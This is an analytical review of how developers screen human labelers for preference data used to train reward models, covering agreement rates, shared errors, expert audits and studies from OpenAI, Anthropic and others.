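A guess between two options is right half the time, so a labeler who can judge 70 percent of the items and guesses on the rest will average 85 percent. If the cut-off is also 85 percent, a longer test won't keep this labeler out, because their average already meets it. The developer would have to raise the cut-off or find out which items the labeler guessed on, for instance by asking for reasons.

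Common ways of building tests make the problem worse by favoring easy questions. *Predicting the Relative Difficulty of Single Sentences With and Without Surrounding Context* (2016) used gold pairs different enough that workers could easily answer them, then required 85 percent accuracy. In the evaluation of *SemStyle* (2018), a system that writes image captions in different styles, the researchers revised or removed gold questions that workers kept getting wrong and added others on which all three workers had agreed. A question that everyone gets wrong may have a bad gold label, or it may be the only one in the set that requires knowledge most workers lack. *A Survey on Task Assignment in Crowdsourcing* advises that a qualification test should cover the different questions in the task, which for preference labeling would mean including the hard ones.

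### When the researcher can be wrong

So far the calculations have treated the gold labels as correct. If the researcher who wrote them is sometimes wrong, agreement and accuracy come apart, and for items with two options a short formula describes how. Let a be the labeler's accuracy and r the researcher's. They agree when both are right or both are wrong. If their errors are independent, meaning that a mistake by one tells you nothing about whether the other is mistaken on that item, then

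agreement = ar + (1 − a)(1 − r).

Suppose a researcher is right 90 percent of the time, one labeler is right 90 percent of the time, and another is right 60 percent of the time. The formula gives the better labeler an agreement rate of 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82 percent, and the weaker one 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1, or 58 percent. The 30-point gap in accuracy shrinks to 24 points in agreement, but the test still ranks the labelers correctly, and roughly 20 items would usually be enough to tell them apart.

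Now suppose the items are about drug interactions and the researcher is right only 65 percent of the time. The better labeler's agreement rate falls to 62 percent and the weaker one's to 53 percent. A labeler who was always right would agree with the researcher only 65 percent of the time, and would usually fail a test with a 75 percent cut-off. To distinguish the two labelers as reliably as before, the developer would need about 200 items instead of 20. The closer the researcher's accuracy is to chance, the more items the test needs to detect the same difference between labelers.

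The formula can also be used to estimate accuracy from agreement. When OpenAI researchers compared the hardest summaries, two of them agreed about 65 percent of the time. If both were equally accurate and their errors were independent, each was right about 77 percent of the time by some common standard. But this estimate depends on the errors being independent, and there is good reason to doubt that they were.

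Cheng, Asi and Duchi (2026), in *How many labelers do you have?*, make a similar assumption in a mathematical model of labeling. In the model, all labelers apply the same underlying rule, with noise that is independent between labelers, and each labeler is more likely to be right than wrong on every item. Cheng and colleagues describe the model as stylized and use it to prove when training on every label works better than training on the majority's choice. The model leaves out items on which most people are wrong for the same reason, and people's preference for assertive answers makes such items likely.

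How often a labeler and a researcher agree depends on how much their mistakes overlap, as well as on how accurate each of them is. Suppose each is right on 65 percent of items. If their errors are independent, they agree on 54.5 percent of items. Now suppose that on a quarter of the items, the wrong answer is so fluent that both choose it, while their errors on the rest are independent and each is still right 65 percent of the time overall. They agree on every item that fooled them both and on about 77 percent of the rest, or 83 percent overall. If they make exactly the same mistakes, they agree on every item, although the labeler is still wrong on 35 percent of them.

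More generally, shared errors add 2c to the formula, where c is the covariance between the labeler being right and the researcher being right (a measure of how strongly the two are associated). The agreement rate alone can't separate this term from accuracy.

Shared errors can even make a less accurate labeler score higher than a more accurate one. A pharmacist who is always right agrees with the researcher on only the 65 percent of items that the researcher gets right, while the labeler who falls for the fluent answers agrees on 83 percent. With a cut-off of 75 percent, the test would tend to admit the labeler and reject the pharmacist. Feedback during the test could strengthen this effect, since a candidate who learns why the researchers preferred the ibuprofen answer is being taught to make the same mistake.

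This example is extreme, because nobody would knowingly set a drug-interaction test with gold labels that are wrong a third of the time. The researchers are probably right on most items, so agreement with them is a reasonable stand-in for accuracy. Agreement is least reliable on items that the researchers find persuasive and haven't checked, which are also the items where a better-informed labeler would be most useful.

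### Whether one skill covers easy and hard items

Even a test with perfect gold labels and plenty of items may contain too few hard ones. Whether that matters depends on how ability on easy items relates to ability on hard ones. Wilcox (1980), in *Determining the length of a criterion-referenced test*, notes that a test score may represent a person's chance of getting a typical item right, the share of a set of skills they have acquired, or their position on an underlying trait. The binomial calculations used the first of these. Predicting performance on hard items from easy ones requires a theory of the underlying skills or trait.

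A one-skill model gives each person a single level of ability and each item a single level of difficulty. In the simplest version, the Rasch model, the chance of a correct answer depends only on ability minus difficulty, as *Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading* (2026) explains. The chance is 50 percent when the two are equal and rises along an S-shaped curve as ability increases relative to difficulty. The model needs a small change for two-option comparisons, because even someone with no ability is right half the time by guessing. The curve can run from 50 to 100 percent instead of from 0 to 100.

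Suppose two labelers have abilities of 3 and 1 on this adjusted scale. The calculation gives them chances of 99 and 94 percent on an easy item with difficulty −1, and 87 and 63 percent on a hard item with difficulty 2. The abler labeler is ahead on both, so a test with enough easy items would also rank the two correctly for hard work. But because nearly everyone does well on easy items, the developer would need roughly four times as many of them as hard ones to tell these two labelers apart. *A priori reliability of tests with cut score* (Magnano, Tannoia and Andrà, 2013) uses the Rasch model to calculate the exact chance that a test with a cut-off misclassifies a person of given ability. A developer could do the same before choosing a test, as long as the one-skill assumption held.

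In a separate-knowledge model, easy items depend on care and reading ability, and hard items depend on knowing the subject. A hurried pharmacist might get 85 percent of the easy items and 90 percent of the hard items on drug interactions right, while a careful literature graduate might get 97 percent and 50 percent. A test of easy items would rank the graduate first. Its scores might still partly predict accuracy on hard items if the more careful applicants also tended to know more, but the prediction would not carry over to a pool where care and knowledge didn't go together. Skill in one subject might also be a poor predictor of skill in another.

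A small experiment on cattle images offers some support for each model. In *Exploring Effectiveness of Inter-Microtask Qualification Tests in Crowdsourcing*, Morinaga, Saito and colleagues (2020) gave workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, either an easy test or a hard one. The easy test had ten images and asked whether a balloon-like membrane was visible behind a cow. The hard test had seven images and asked whether one cow was mounting another and, if not, which of four descriptions fitted. Workers who passed then did the easy or hard task at full scale. Three workers labeled each image, and the researchers combined their answers by a weighted vote.

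On the hard task, workers who had taken no test were 64.5 percent accurate, compared with 71.7 percent for those who had passed the easy test and 76.1 percent for those who had passed the hard test. The easy test therefore achieved more than half of the hard test's improvement. Workers who had passed the hard test were also the most accurate on the easy task, at 96.4 percent, ahead of those who had passed the easy test. Morinaga and colleagues suggest that the tests may have measured general qualities such as diligence, as a one-skill model would predict.

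But they also recruited workers with Amazon's Masters badge, a general certification whose criteria are unclear. These workers scored above average on the easy task, at 94.4 percent, but worst of all on the hard one, at 52.8 percent. The groups that had passed a test or held the badge had only 16 to 26 people each, so a few unusual workers could have changed any of these results.

The images also differed from many comparisons that require expertise, because a worker could see most of what was needed by looking closely. Rereading the two answers won't help a labeler who doesn't know that warfarin and ibuprofen interact. The labeler could look it up, though, and a diligent one is more likely to do so. The one-skill model is therefore more plausible where labelers have time and permission to search than where they must judge only what is on the screen, as in DeepMind's project.

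To find out whether labelers' performance depends more on one general skill or on separate knowledge of each subject, a developer would need the same people's answers to easy items and to hard items from several subjects. If it depends on one skill, people will rank in much the same order on easy items, hard medical items and hard legal items. If it depends on separate knowledge, easy scores will predict hard scores poorly, and scores on some medical items will predict scores on other medical items much better than scores on legal ones.

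The analysis would have to allow for luck in both sets of scores. A test's reliability is the share of the variation in its scores that reflects real differences between people. If the easy and hard tests each have a reliability of 0.5, their scores will show a correlation of only 0.5 even if the underlying abilities are perfectly correlated. A weak correlation between two short tests would therefore not refute the one-skill model, and the developer would need dozens of hard items per person to learn much.

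Statistical methods such as GLAD, which *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) mentions, can estimate each labeler's ability and each item's difficulty without gold labels. But these methods infer the correct answers from labelers' choices, so if most labelers choose the fluent but wrong answer, they will tend to rate the pharmacist who disagrees as less able.

A developer may not have the records it needs to check whether its screening test works. Standard reward model training pools all comparisons and, as *PEBS* (2026) notes, drops the identity of the person who made each one. The check requires the developer to keep that identity and link it to the screening scores. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026), which draws on interviews with people who work on labeled data, finds that some of them already check informally whether labels predict what they should. It recommends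 that they specify the prediction in advance and publish the result.

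## How screened labelers agreed with researchers once at work

Some developers kept measuring agreement after they hired their labelers. Many of these labelers had passed a screening test, so the records are the closest thing to a follow-up of screening. However, the developers did not publish individual labelers' screening scores alongside their later agreement rates, so the records show how whole teams did but not whether people who scored higher in screening did better afterwards.

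### Agreement on Reddit summaries

Stiennon and colleagues published the most detail. They usually gave each comparison to only one labeler, but drew 10 to 20 percent of each labeler's questions from a shared pool to measure how often labelers agreed with one another. The researchers occasionally did comparisons too. They showed labelers the cases on which people had disagreed, discussed difficult ones in a chat room and on video calls, and fired the worst performers. To check whether labelers' standards were drifting, they included pairs in most batches that set a baseline model's summary against one written by a person, and tracked how often labelers preferred each. The rates stayed roughly constant.

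In the comparisons that trained the reward model, labelers agreed with researchers an estimated 73 percent of the time and with each other 72 percent of the time. Both rates exclude cases in which someone had no preference, so guessing would produce 50 percent agreement. The raw rates are not comparable with those from OpenAI's 2019 experiments, because labelers there chose among four outputs. Agreement between labelers and researchers, measured as a share of the distance from guessing to perfect agreement, was 17 to 25 percent in 2019 and 46 percent in the later comparisons.

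The researchers most often labeled pairs of summaries from the same small model. On these pairs, labelers agreed with researchers 77 percent of the time, and researchers agreed with each other 73 percent of the time. The standard errors are 2 and 4 points, so the labelers' apparent lead could easily be chance, but a shortfall as large as the one in 2019 is very unlikely. Labelers agreed with each other on only about 69 percent of such pairs. In 2019, labelers had agreed with each other about summaries more often than with researchers, which suggested that they were using a different standard. The later pattern, with labelers agreeing more often with researchers than with each other, is what one would expect if they were trying to apply the researchers' standard and sometimes made mistakes.

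Screening alone doesn't explain this agreement. The labelers also had paid training, long instructions and regular feedback. Before reading a post, they wrote down what they took each summary to mean, which revealed ambiguities they might otherwise have missed.

### What the hardest pairs had in common

Agreement with researchers ranged from about 65 percent for the least proficient labelers on the most difficult comparisons to about 85 percent for the most proficient labelers on the easiest. The easiest comparisons paired a summary from a model with one written by a person. The most difficult paired two summaries from a single model that OpenAI had already trained by reinforcement learning, sampled with a setting that varies the wording. Two summaries by the same model tend to have similar strengths and faults, so these comparisons were difficult because the summaries were close in quality,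 not because judging them required expertise.

Stiennon and colleagues give an example of a difficult pair, picked from ten on which labelers had split. In the post being summarized, a woman planning her wedding dreads a trip to look at dresses. Her mother left when she was 14, and she is afraid of crying in front of her future mother-in-law, who is coming along. She also has trouble getting her bridal party together. One summary covers both the dresses and the bridal party but adds doubts about trying dresses on, which she never quite expresses. The other covers only her expectation that she will cry and offend her mother-in-law, which is accurate but leaves out most of the post. Four labelers chose the first summary and three the second. The instructions ranked essence above accuracy only loosely, so it is hard to call either group wrong.

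The range from 65 to 85 percent reflects both the labeler's skill and the pair's difficulty, since both change from one end to the other. Researchers' agreement with each other was about 15 points lower on the hardest pairs than on the easiest, a rough indication of the effect of difficulty. If difficulty lowered labelers' agreement with researchers by the same amount, differences between labelers would account for only about five of the 20 points. All of these rates are approximate, and the two effects may not simply add up. Separating the effects would require comparing the best and worst labelers on the hardest pairs, but the researchers did not report each group's results.

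On those pairs, the least proficient labelers agreed with researchers about as often as researchers agreed with each other, so a single researcher's choice is a poor standard for judging labelers. Using answers that the researchers had settled in discussion would have made it easier to tell which labelers were better, at least at judging what the researchers wanted.

Labelers also disagreed with one another on pairs like these. When both summaries came from OpenAI's larger model trained on human feedback, two labelers agreed about 60 percent of the time, with a standard error of 6 points. A rule based only on length matched labelers' choices 56 percent of the time.

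### Dropping labelers and combining their choices

Stiennon and colleagues tried to improve their data by removing some of it, but this generally made the reward model less accurate. Labelers recorded their confidence on a nine-point scale. For each labeler, the researchers found the confidence level above which the labeler's choices would match the researchers' choices 80 percent of the time on average. Choices below that level were less useful for training, but including them still improved the reward model. Leaving out the labelers who agreed least with the researchers did not help either.

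This comes close to testing whether agreement identifies the labelers whose labels are useful, and the result is discouraging, but it is weak evidence against screening. The labelers had all passed the training round, and the worst had already been fired, so those left to drop may have been nearly as good as the rest. Dropping people also shrinks the dataset, and a larger dataset can be more useful than a cleaner one because scattered errors do little harm to reward models. The researchers also selected reward models by how well they predicted labelers' choices, so a mistake that most labelers shared would have counted as a correct answer.

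Combining labels worked better than dropping labelers. For pairs that enough people had judged, taking the most common choice among three labelers raised agreement with researchers from 72 to 77 percent. If each labeler had had an independent 72 percent chance of matching the researcher on every pair, a majority of three would have matched about 81 percent of the time. The gain may have been smaller because everyone was nearly guessing on some pairs, so a vote added little. On others, the labelers may have shared a view that the researcher did not hold, or the researcher may have made a mistake. The agreement rates can't separate these explanations.

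A majority vote removes errors that labelers make independently, but it makes an error more likely when most labelers share it. Suppose each labeler has a 30 percent chance of recognizing that ibuprofen is the dangerous answer in the warfarin comparison. A majority of three then has about a 22 percent chance of choosing the safe answer. Stiennon and colleagues usually collected only one label per comparison because they wanted as many comparisons as possible.

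### Screened and unscreened labelers for InstructGPT

OpenAI's second group of InstructGPT labelers came from the same vendors as the first but did not take the screening test. Ouyang and colleagues report that the screened labelers agreed with each other 72.6 ± 1.5 percent of the time, and the unscreened labelers 77.3 ± 1.3 percent. Given those margins, the gap is larger than chance would readily explain.

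The rates measure agreement within each group, and shared mistakes raise agreement just as accuracy does, so they don't establish that the screening test failed. OpenAI did not report how often either group agreed with its researchers. It had also designed the test largely around sensitive content and used it to assemble a varied team, which might well disagree more than other teams.

The two groups may also have judged comparisons of different difficulty. Most of the training comparisons were between models at the same stage of training, whose outputs tend to be similar. The unscreened group produced no training data and may have worked mainly on evaluations, which compared InstructGPT with weaker models. Labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3, its predecessor, 85 percent of the time, and two people usually agree when one output is that much better. Ouyang and colleagues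 do not specify which comparisons went into each agreement rate.

The result undercuts the use of agreement among labelers as a sign that screening has worked. Ouyang and colleagues called their rates "quite high" and compared them with researchers' 73 percent agreement about summaries. By that reasoning, the labelers who did not take the screening test were the better team. The result also weakens the case that a developer needs such a test to get consistent labels, at least when it hires through vendors who may do some vetting of their own.

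The unscreened labelers also preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the screened ones. Separately, the researchers divided their labelers into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time and tested them on the fifth. The reward models predicted the choices of the group they had not seen 69.6 percent of the time, compared with 72.4 percent for the groups they had trained on. Screened and unscreened labelers would probably have given a developer the same answer about which of two quite different models people like better, but that question is much easier than which of two similar medical answers contains a mistake.

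### Labelers chosen for their writing

Anthropic selected labelers for the quality of their conversations rather than for agreement. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) describe labelers who chatted with a model and, at each turn, chose the better of two replies, or the more harmful one when their task was to provoke bad behavior. The researchers guessed that people who wrote well and held interesting conversations would also judge replies well. They started with U.S. workers who held Amazon's Masters badge, the certification whose holders did worst on the hard task in the cattle experiment. About 20 of these workers had produced some 80 percent of the data. The researchers read their conversations and kept the workers whose dialogues were sophisticated and varied. They later vetted freelancers on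 Upwork in a similarly light way.

Bai and colleagues later checked how often labelers and researchers agreed on about 320 comparisons, and found agreement about 63 percent of the time. They called this poor compared with OpenAI's results. They also suspected that the sample was unrepresentative, because their reward model predicted labelers' choices several percentage points less accurately on it than on the full test set. With a sample this size, sampling error alone is nearly three points.

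Anthropic's labelers agreed with researchers 10 to 14 points less often than those who judged summaries for OpenAI, but the gap can't be attributed to screening alone because almost everything else differed too. OpenAI's labelers compared short summaries of a post they could read, under detailed instructions. Anthropic's judged open conversations on any topic, and the company largely left them to decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. That freedom would lower agreement even among equally capable people. The comparison supports the modest claim that people agree with researchers more often when they are selected, trained and instructed to do so.

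The labels were useful despite the low agreement. Anthropic tested its reward model on pairs of answers that its researchers had written to illustrate helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. The model picked the intended answer 86 percent of the time, above the average of 75 percent that another research group had reported for people. Training on tens of thousands of comparisons evidently averaged out much of the individual disagreement.

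Among the remaining errors, the three in which the reward model was most confident each paired an answer that admitted ignorance with one that was polished and misleading. The worst was about the American presidential election. The reward model gave a much higher score to an answer that put the total number of electors at 270 (it is 538) and the number needed to win at 250 (it is 270). Anthropic's researchers had written that answer, and it was unlike anything in the model's training data, so the labelers may not be to blame. Still, Bai and colleagues told labelers that lying isn't helpful but did not expect them to do much fact-checking. They found that labelers often preferred replies containing broken web links, even though testing a link takes a few seconds and no expertise.

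### From nine out of ten to two in three

In *HREF*, Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2024) screened labelers with a test of ten easy pairs, then had the 16 people they hired judge 1,752 real pairs, with four people on each. Each person's choice matched the most common choice among the other three 67.0 percent of the time. Random picks would have matched 48.2 percent of the time, which is below half because labelers could also declare a tie.

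The drop from at least 90 percent to 67 percent is partly due to a change in what was measured, since the test compared people with the developers' answers and the later figure compares them with each other. Even so, it shows that a score on easy pairs is a poor guide to consistency on ordinary ones. The real pairs weren't designed to be especially hard, since many compared a much smaller model with a very large one.

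Agreement also depended on the type of task. It was highest, at 74.3 percent, for reasoning about numbers in a table, and lowest, at 59.5 percent, for open questions such as whether tomatoes contain MSG. When the prompt included a passage containing the answer, agreement was 71.9 percent. Lyu and colleagues attribute the low rates to open-ended tasks on which people weigh content, detail and tone differently. Missing knowledge could contribute too, because open questions come with nothing to check the answers against. For open questions, always choosing the shorter answer matched the majority 61.6 percent of the time, slightly more often than another labeler did.

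The table gathers the main rates. Because the tasks and the standards of comparison differ, it can't rank the methods of selection.

| Labelers | How the developer selected them | Agreement with | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues, training comparisons | Paid training round with minimum speed and agreement | Researchers | 73% |
| Stiennon and colleagues, pairs from one small model | Same | Researchers | 77% |
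| Ouyang and colleagues, screened | Four-part test, largely about sensitive content | Each other | 72.6% |
| Ouyang and colleagues, unscreened | Same vendors, no test | Each other | 77.3% |
| Bai and colleagues | Spot-checks of writing | Researchers | About 63% |
| Lyu and colleagues | Nine of ten easy pairs | Most common choice of three others | 67.0% |

### How often people agree with themselves

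A labeler whose judgments change from one day to the next can't agree reliably with anyone. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people recruited online compared pairs of answers to questions they had once asked ChatGPT. One answer in each pair drew on personal details about them. Three days later, ten of them judged 75 of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer 68 percent of the time. They repeated 74 percent of the choices where they had first called an answer much better, and 59 percent where they had called it slightly better.

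Agreement rates of 65 to 77 percent are compatible with labelers and researchers who want the same thing but judge inconsistently. Suppose a person has a fixed probability p of choosing the answer they would favor on reflection. Two of their own judgments of the same comparison will match with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is 68 percent when p is 80 percent. If a researcher would favor the same answers on reflection, the two would agree 80 percent of the time if the researcher were perfectly consistent, and 68 percent of the time if the researcher were as inconsistent as the labeler.

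That calculation uses a figure from people who, unlike screened labelers, had not passed a labeler test. They were judging how much they liked answers about their own lives, for which there is no outside standard. With only 75 repeats, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from the high fifties to the high seventies. A switch to "about the same" also counted as a mismatch. However, the researchers had chosen pairs whose answers differed substantially. Developers could measure this rate in their own teams by slipping old comparisons back into the queue.

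Inconsistency explains only part of the disagreement. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examined why labelers disagreed in two public datasets in which several people had judged each pair. Labelers clearly diverged on 39 percent of pairs in the first dataset and 24 percent in the second. The researchers read samples of these pairs and noted the causes of disagreement, often more than one per pair. Length was a factor in 38 percent of the sampled disagreements in the first dataset and 44 percent in the second, and an unclear request was a factor in about a fifth of each sample. Factual mistakes and other outright errors contributed to 14 percent in the first and 24 percent in the second.

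Multiplying the two sets of figures gives an estimate that only about 5 or 6 percent of all pairs in either dataset had a disagreement involving an error. A labeler who became much better at catching errors would therefore barely change their overall agreement rate, while one who learned how long the researchers like answers to be could raise it a good deal. The estimate leaves out any errors that Zhang and colleagues missed, and any that fooled every labeler, since those would not have produced a disagreement to study.

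### Screening for an ability the work requires

The clearest benefit of screening in recent work comes from judging images. *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons* (Aczel, Theis and Wattenhofer, 2026) studied people who compared pictures produced by 28 image-compression models. The screened group had passed checks of color vision, contrast sensitivity and display quality. The researchers repeatedly resampled the judges, ranked the models from each resample, and checked whether the top model was also first on the official leaderboard of a compression contest. It was first in 97 to 100 percent of resamples with screened judges, depending on the statistical method, compared with 24 to 61 percent with the unscreened set.

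Screening had less effect on the rest of the ranking. The correlation with the leaderboard's full order was about 0.92 with screened judges and 0.84 with the unscreened set, where 1 is a perfect match. It is probably easy to put most of the 28 models in rough order, and harder to pick the best from a few that are nearly equal. If so, screening made the most difference on close comparisons.

The size of the effect is uncertain. Aczel and colleagues describe the unscreened set as including all judges, but they also report separate results for a set labeled "all," on which their own method found the top model 99 percent of the time. The unscreened set may therefore be a smaller group of people who had not passed the checks, and its results could be poor partly because it had fewer judgments. Two of the researchers, Aczel and Theis, also worked for Mabyduck, which sells this kind of evaluation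 and paid for the study.

Even a smaller effect would be informative, because these checks tested whether candidates could see the differences the job required them to judge, not whether they shared anyone's preferences. For text, the nearest equivalents are Meta's reading test for Llama 2 and OpenAI's mathematics test for PRM800K. Neither company reported how well the people who failed would have done the work.

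## What experts found when they rechecked labelers' judgments

Expert audits can catch mistakes that labelers and researchers share, but what they can establish depends on whether the experts know more than the labelers or only have more time. A pharmacist who rechecks the warfarin comparison knows about the drug interaction, but a researcher who rechecks a summary may know no more than the labeler and add only greater care or a second opinion.

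### High agreement without evidence of correctness

*A Needle in a Haystack* (Zhang, Mille and colleagues, 2022) came closest to testing whether screening produces correct labels. The researchers built a screening test on Amazon Mechanical Turk to find dependable labelers for judging summaries, and later compared the people who passed with experts.

Candidates had to be in the United States and have more than 1,000 approved tasks and an approval rate of at least 99 percent. Two hundred took the test. They read definitions and worked examples, restated the instructions in their own words, and judged three summaries on six qualities, such as whether the article contained everything in the summary. The researchers set the gold labels themselves. Sixty-two people failed an attention check that told them to ignore the task and select particular answers. Eight candidates got everything right, and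 another 18 made one mistake.

Those 26 could go on to a second stage, which involved about an hour of scoring 40 summaries from 1 to 10 on how well they captured an article's important points. Twelve finished, and everyone who completed all the items passed, so this stage tested stamina more than judgment. One of the twelve submitted most of the items in less time than an average reader would need to read the article alone.

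All twelve accepted a final task, and eight finished it within a week. In each of 30 sets, they compared four summaries with a reference summary. They scored, from 1 to 5, how much of each summary's information appeared in the reference and how much of the reference's information appeared in the summary. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when everyone gives identical scores and 0 when they agree no more than chance would predict. The eight labelers reached 0.53. Another 276 workers, who met the same basic requirements but had not taken the test, reached 0.08, so the screening worked very well for getting consistent labels.

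Screening did not demonstrably produce correct judgments. The researchers drew 50 of the scoring questions at random and compared the screened labelers' median scores with those of a group of experts. The rank correlation, which is 1 if two sets of scores put the items in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated, was 0.03. The researchers had also used a statistical filter to pick the most reliable-looking people from the 276 who had skipped the test, and that group's correlation with the experts was 0.10. Eight workers from CloudResearch, a service that helps researchers find good labelers, agreed with one another almost as well as the screened group did, and their correlation with the experts was 0.08.

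Zhang and colleagues caution that the margins of error are too wide for any conclusion about how labelers' scores relate to experts'. For the screened group, the 95 percent interval runs from −0.61 to 0.65, so their scores could have had a moderate positive or a moderate negative correlation with the experts'. This interval is surprisingly wide. By the usual approximation, 50 independent items would give an interval of about −0.25 to 0.31, and the published one is closer to what ten items would give.

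Even so, the interval makes it unlikely that labelers and experts applied the same standard and differed only through random inconsistency. The experts' alpha was 0.52, about the same as the labelers'. If the two groups had shared a standard, the expected correlation between their medians would be roughly 0.8, because combining several people's scores cancels much of the noise. That is above the top of the interval. This rough calculation treats medians as averages and assumes at least two experts.

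Two other results suggest that the labelers shared an interpretation of the task that differed from the experts'. The screened labelers' scores correlated significantly with those of the CloudResearch workers, although the two groups were recruited differently. Scores from GPT-4, an OpenAI model, correlated with the experts' scores at 0.83, so the experts were following some pattern that a rater outside their group could reproduce.

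This doesn't establish that the experts were right. How much of one summary's content appears in another is partly a matter of degree, so a careful person could use the five-point scale differently from the experts. The screening test also used yes-or-no questions about six qualities, while labelers in the final task gave graded scores on something else. Still, everyone in the screened group had made at most one mistake against the researchers' gold labels, and they were not detectably more correct than people who had never taken the test. Zhang and colleagues recommend adding a separate check of correctness to the screening.

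### Errors in a confident tone

Auditors can check false statements more reliably than coverage. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked labelers to mark errors in news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most of them written by language models. They hired only native English speakers with a 100 percent approval rating on Prolific, an online platform for research participants, and did not give them a screening test. To check whether labelers were paying attention, the researchers included outputs that belonged to a different request. Labelers rated these below the genuine output more than 97 percent of the time, so nearly all of them would probably have passed a short test made of easy pairs.

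In a second experiment, the researchers told the models to write cautiously or authoritatively, or in simple or complex language. Labelers did not see these instructions. The researchers then carefully checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves to estimate how many errors the outputs really contained.

Labelers reported too few factual errors and too few inconsistencies, meaning places where an output misstated something in the request. They missed more of both in authoritative outputs and fewer in cautious ones. Labelers thought the cautious outputs contained more factual errors than the models' ordinary writing, but the researchers found fewer. The cautious outputs tended to be shorter, so they made fewer claims that could be wrong. In the warfarin comparison, a labeler with this tendency would distrust the short answer that recommends checking with the pharmacist and trust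 the one that names a drug and a dose.

Labelers also marked the planted outputs as less factual, even though the instructions told them to judge facts in absolute terms. An accurate product description is still accurate when it appears under the wrong request. Hosking and colleagues suspect that people quickly judge an output as good or bad and then let that impression guide their answers about particular errors. If many labelers form the same impression, they will also agree about errors that none of them has checked. Labelers' agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.64 for factual errors, the lowest of any error type, and 0.94 for refusals to answer.

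Hosking and colleagues also looked at how errors affect overall ratings, which are closer to what a reward model learns from. One group of labelers marked errors and another scored the same outputs from 1 to 5. Refusals lowered the score most, while factual errors and inconsistencies lowered it much less. Since the scorers didn't mark errors themselves, they may have missed them, or noticed them and not minded. In the second experiment, outputs that seemed more assertive tended to get higher scores, with a correlation of 0.68. This could partly be because good answers sound assured.

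The main weakness of the audit is that the researchers served as the experts, and they expected tone to matter. They acknowledge that their labels are not strictly unbiased. They don't claim special knowledge of the subjects, so their main advantage over the labelers was that they took more care.

How much screening could achieve depends on why labelers miss errors. If they lack knowledge, a test with the right questions could in principle identify people who have it. A test may not help if labelers miss errors because checking is tedious, since a candidate who checks every claim in 20 test items may stop doing so once hired. In that case, a developer would have to keep measuring how carefully labelers check during the work, using planted, confidently worded errors, and pay for the time that checking takes.

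### Answers that labelers had called flawless

OpenAI rechecked labels from its own production work in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024). The researchers trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that writes comments on an answer's faults, mainly on code. They then ran it on a large set of answers from ChatGPT's training data that a labeler had rated "flawless." Most of these answers were not about code.

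When CriticGPT flagged a problem in an answer, a labeler reviewed the answer alongside the critique. In 24 percent of these cases, the labeler judged the problem real and serious enough to lower the rating substantially. In a separate recheck without critiques, a second labeler gave a similarly poor rating to only 6 percent of answers that a first labeler had called flawless.

The 24 percent figure covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged, and the researchers don't report how many it flagged, so the figure isn't the share of all answers rated flawless that were actually flawed. It may also include false alarms, because CriticGPT invented problems more often than people did, and a persuasive critique could have convinced a labeler that a sound answer was faulty. The reviewers were other labelers with a model's help, so this was not strictly an expert audit.

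Unaided second labelers rated only 6 percent of the answers poor, which would have reassured a developer that measured only agreement. But agreement can't reveal errors that both labelers missed. If the two percentages referred to the same answers and every problem found with CriticGPT's help was real, an unaided second labeler would have noticed about a quarter of the serious problems. The paper doesn't specify whether the unaided recheck used flagged answers, so the gap may be partly due to CriticGPT picking out the weaker ones.

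McAleese and colleagues also tested labelers on known errors. They paid labelers to insert subtle bugs into Python code that ChatGPT had written and to describe each bug. Other labelers from the same pool then reviewed the code. These reviewers reported a median of five years' experience with Python. They could run the code, consult manuals and decline a task, and they typically spent about 50 minutes on each review. ChatGPT and CriticGPT both caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than the labelers did.

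One of the paper's examples, from a real ChatGPT answer, shows how a competent reader can miss such a fault. A user wants a function that opens files only if they are inside a folder called "/safedir." The code works out the file's full path and checks that it starts with "/safedir." This blocks most files outside the folder, but a path inside a different folder called "/safedir2" also passes the check, so the function would open files there too. A labeler who tests one permitted file and one ordinary forbidden file will see the code behave correctly both times.

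The researchers attribute most of the labelers' shortfall to three causes: the labelers wrote shorter reviews than the models, they sometimes lacked knowledge of a particular software library, and some bugs were very hard to spot. The researchers put the causes in that order, again ranking effort above knowledge.

Labelers made the inserted bugs subtle on purpose, so the bugs were not typical of ChatGPT's errors. They also checked that a model critic missed each bug at least once in three attempts. This selection put the models, but not the human reviewers, at a disadvantage, which makes the models' lead more striking. It also made the bugs harder to find than the ones labelers usually meet. Bugs that labelers had caught in ordinary work were easier to find and less severe, partly because that group includes only bugs someone noticed. A developer that judges its labelers by the errors they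 report will therefore overestimate how well they find errors.

The paper's appendix describes an experiment that is closer to a hard preference comparison. Labelers from the same pool saw two solutions to a competitive programming problem and had to choose the one that passed the problem's automated tests. They had 20 minutes and could not run the code. Their accuracy fell markedly as the problems got harder, and critiques from an early model did not help significantly. The researchers generated many solutions, which let them assemble pairs that labelers struggled to tell apart.

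The same kind of labeler did well or badly here depending on how hard the comparison was, judged by a standard that doesn't depend on taste. A screening test made of the easier pairs would have been little help in predicting performance on the harder ones. But the conditions were severe. The researchers had searched for pairs that people would find difficult, and labelers might have found the failing program in minutes if they could have run both. The paper also doesn't describe how OpenAI had tested these labelers before hiring them. It calls them a representative sample of the experienced people who worked on ChatGPT, and acknowledges that some other people could surely outperform the models.

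### Who counts as an expert

The audits so far used researchers, a panel of specialists in evaluating text, other labelers with a model's help, and an automated test. A developer could also hire more educated labelers and treat their judgments as the expert ones. Zhang and colleagues studied the causes of disagreement in two public datasets for *Diverging Preferences*, and one of these, MultiPref, used a similar criterion. Its makers hired 189 labelers through Prolific and asked whether they had a bachelor's or graduate degree, both to decide who qualified and to determine expertise. Whether a labeler has a degree is easy to verify, but it doesn't show which subjects they know.

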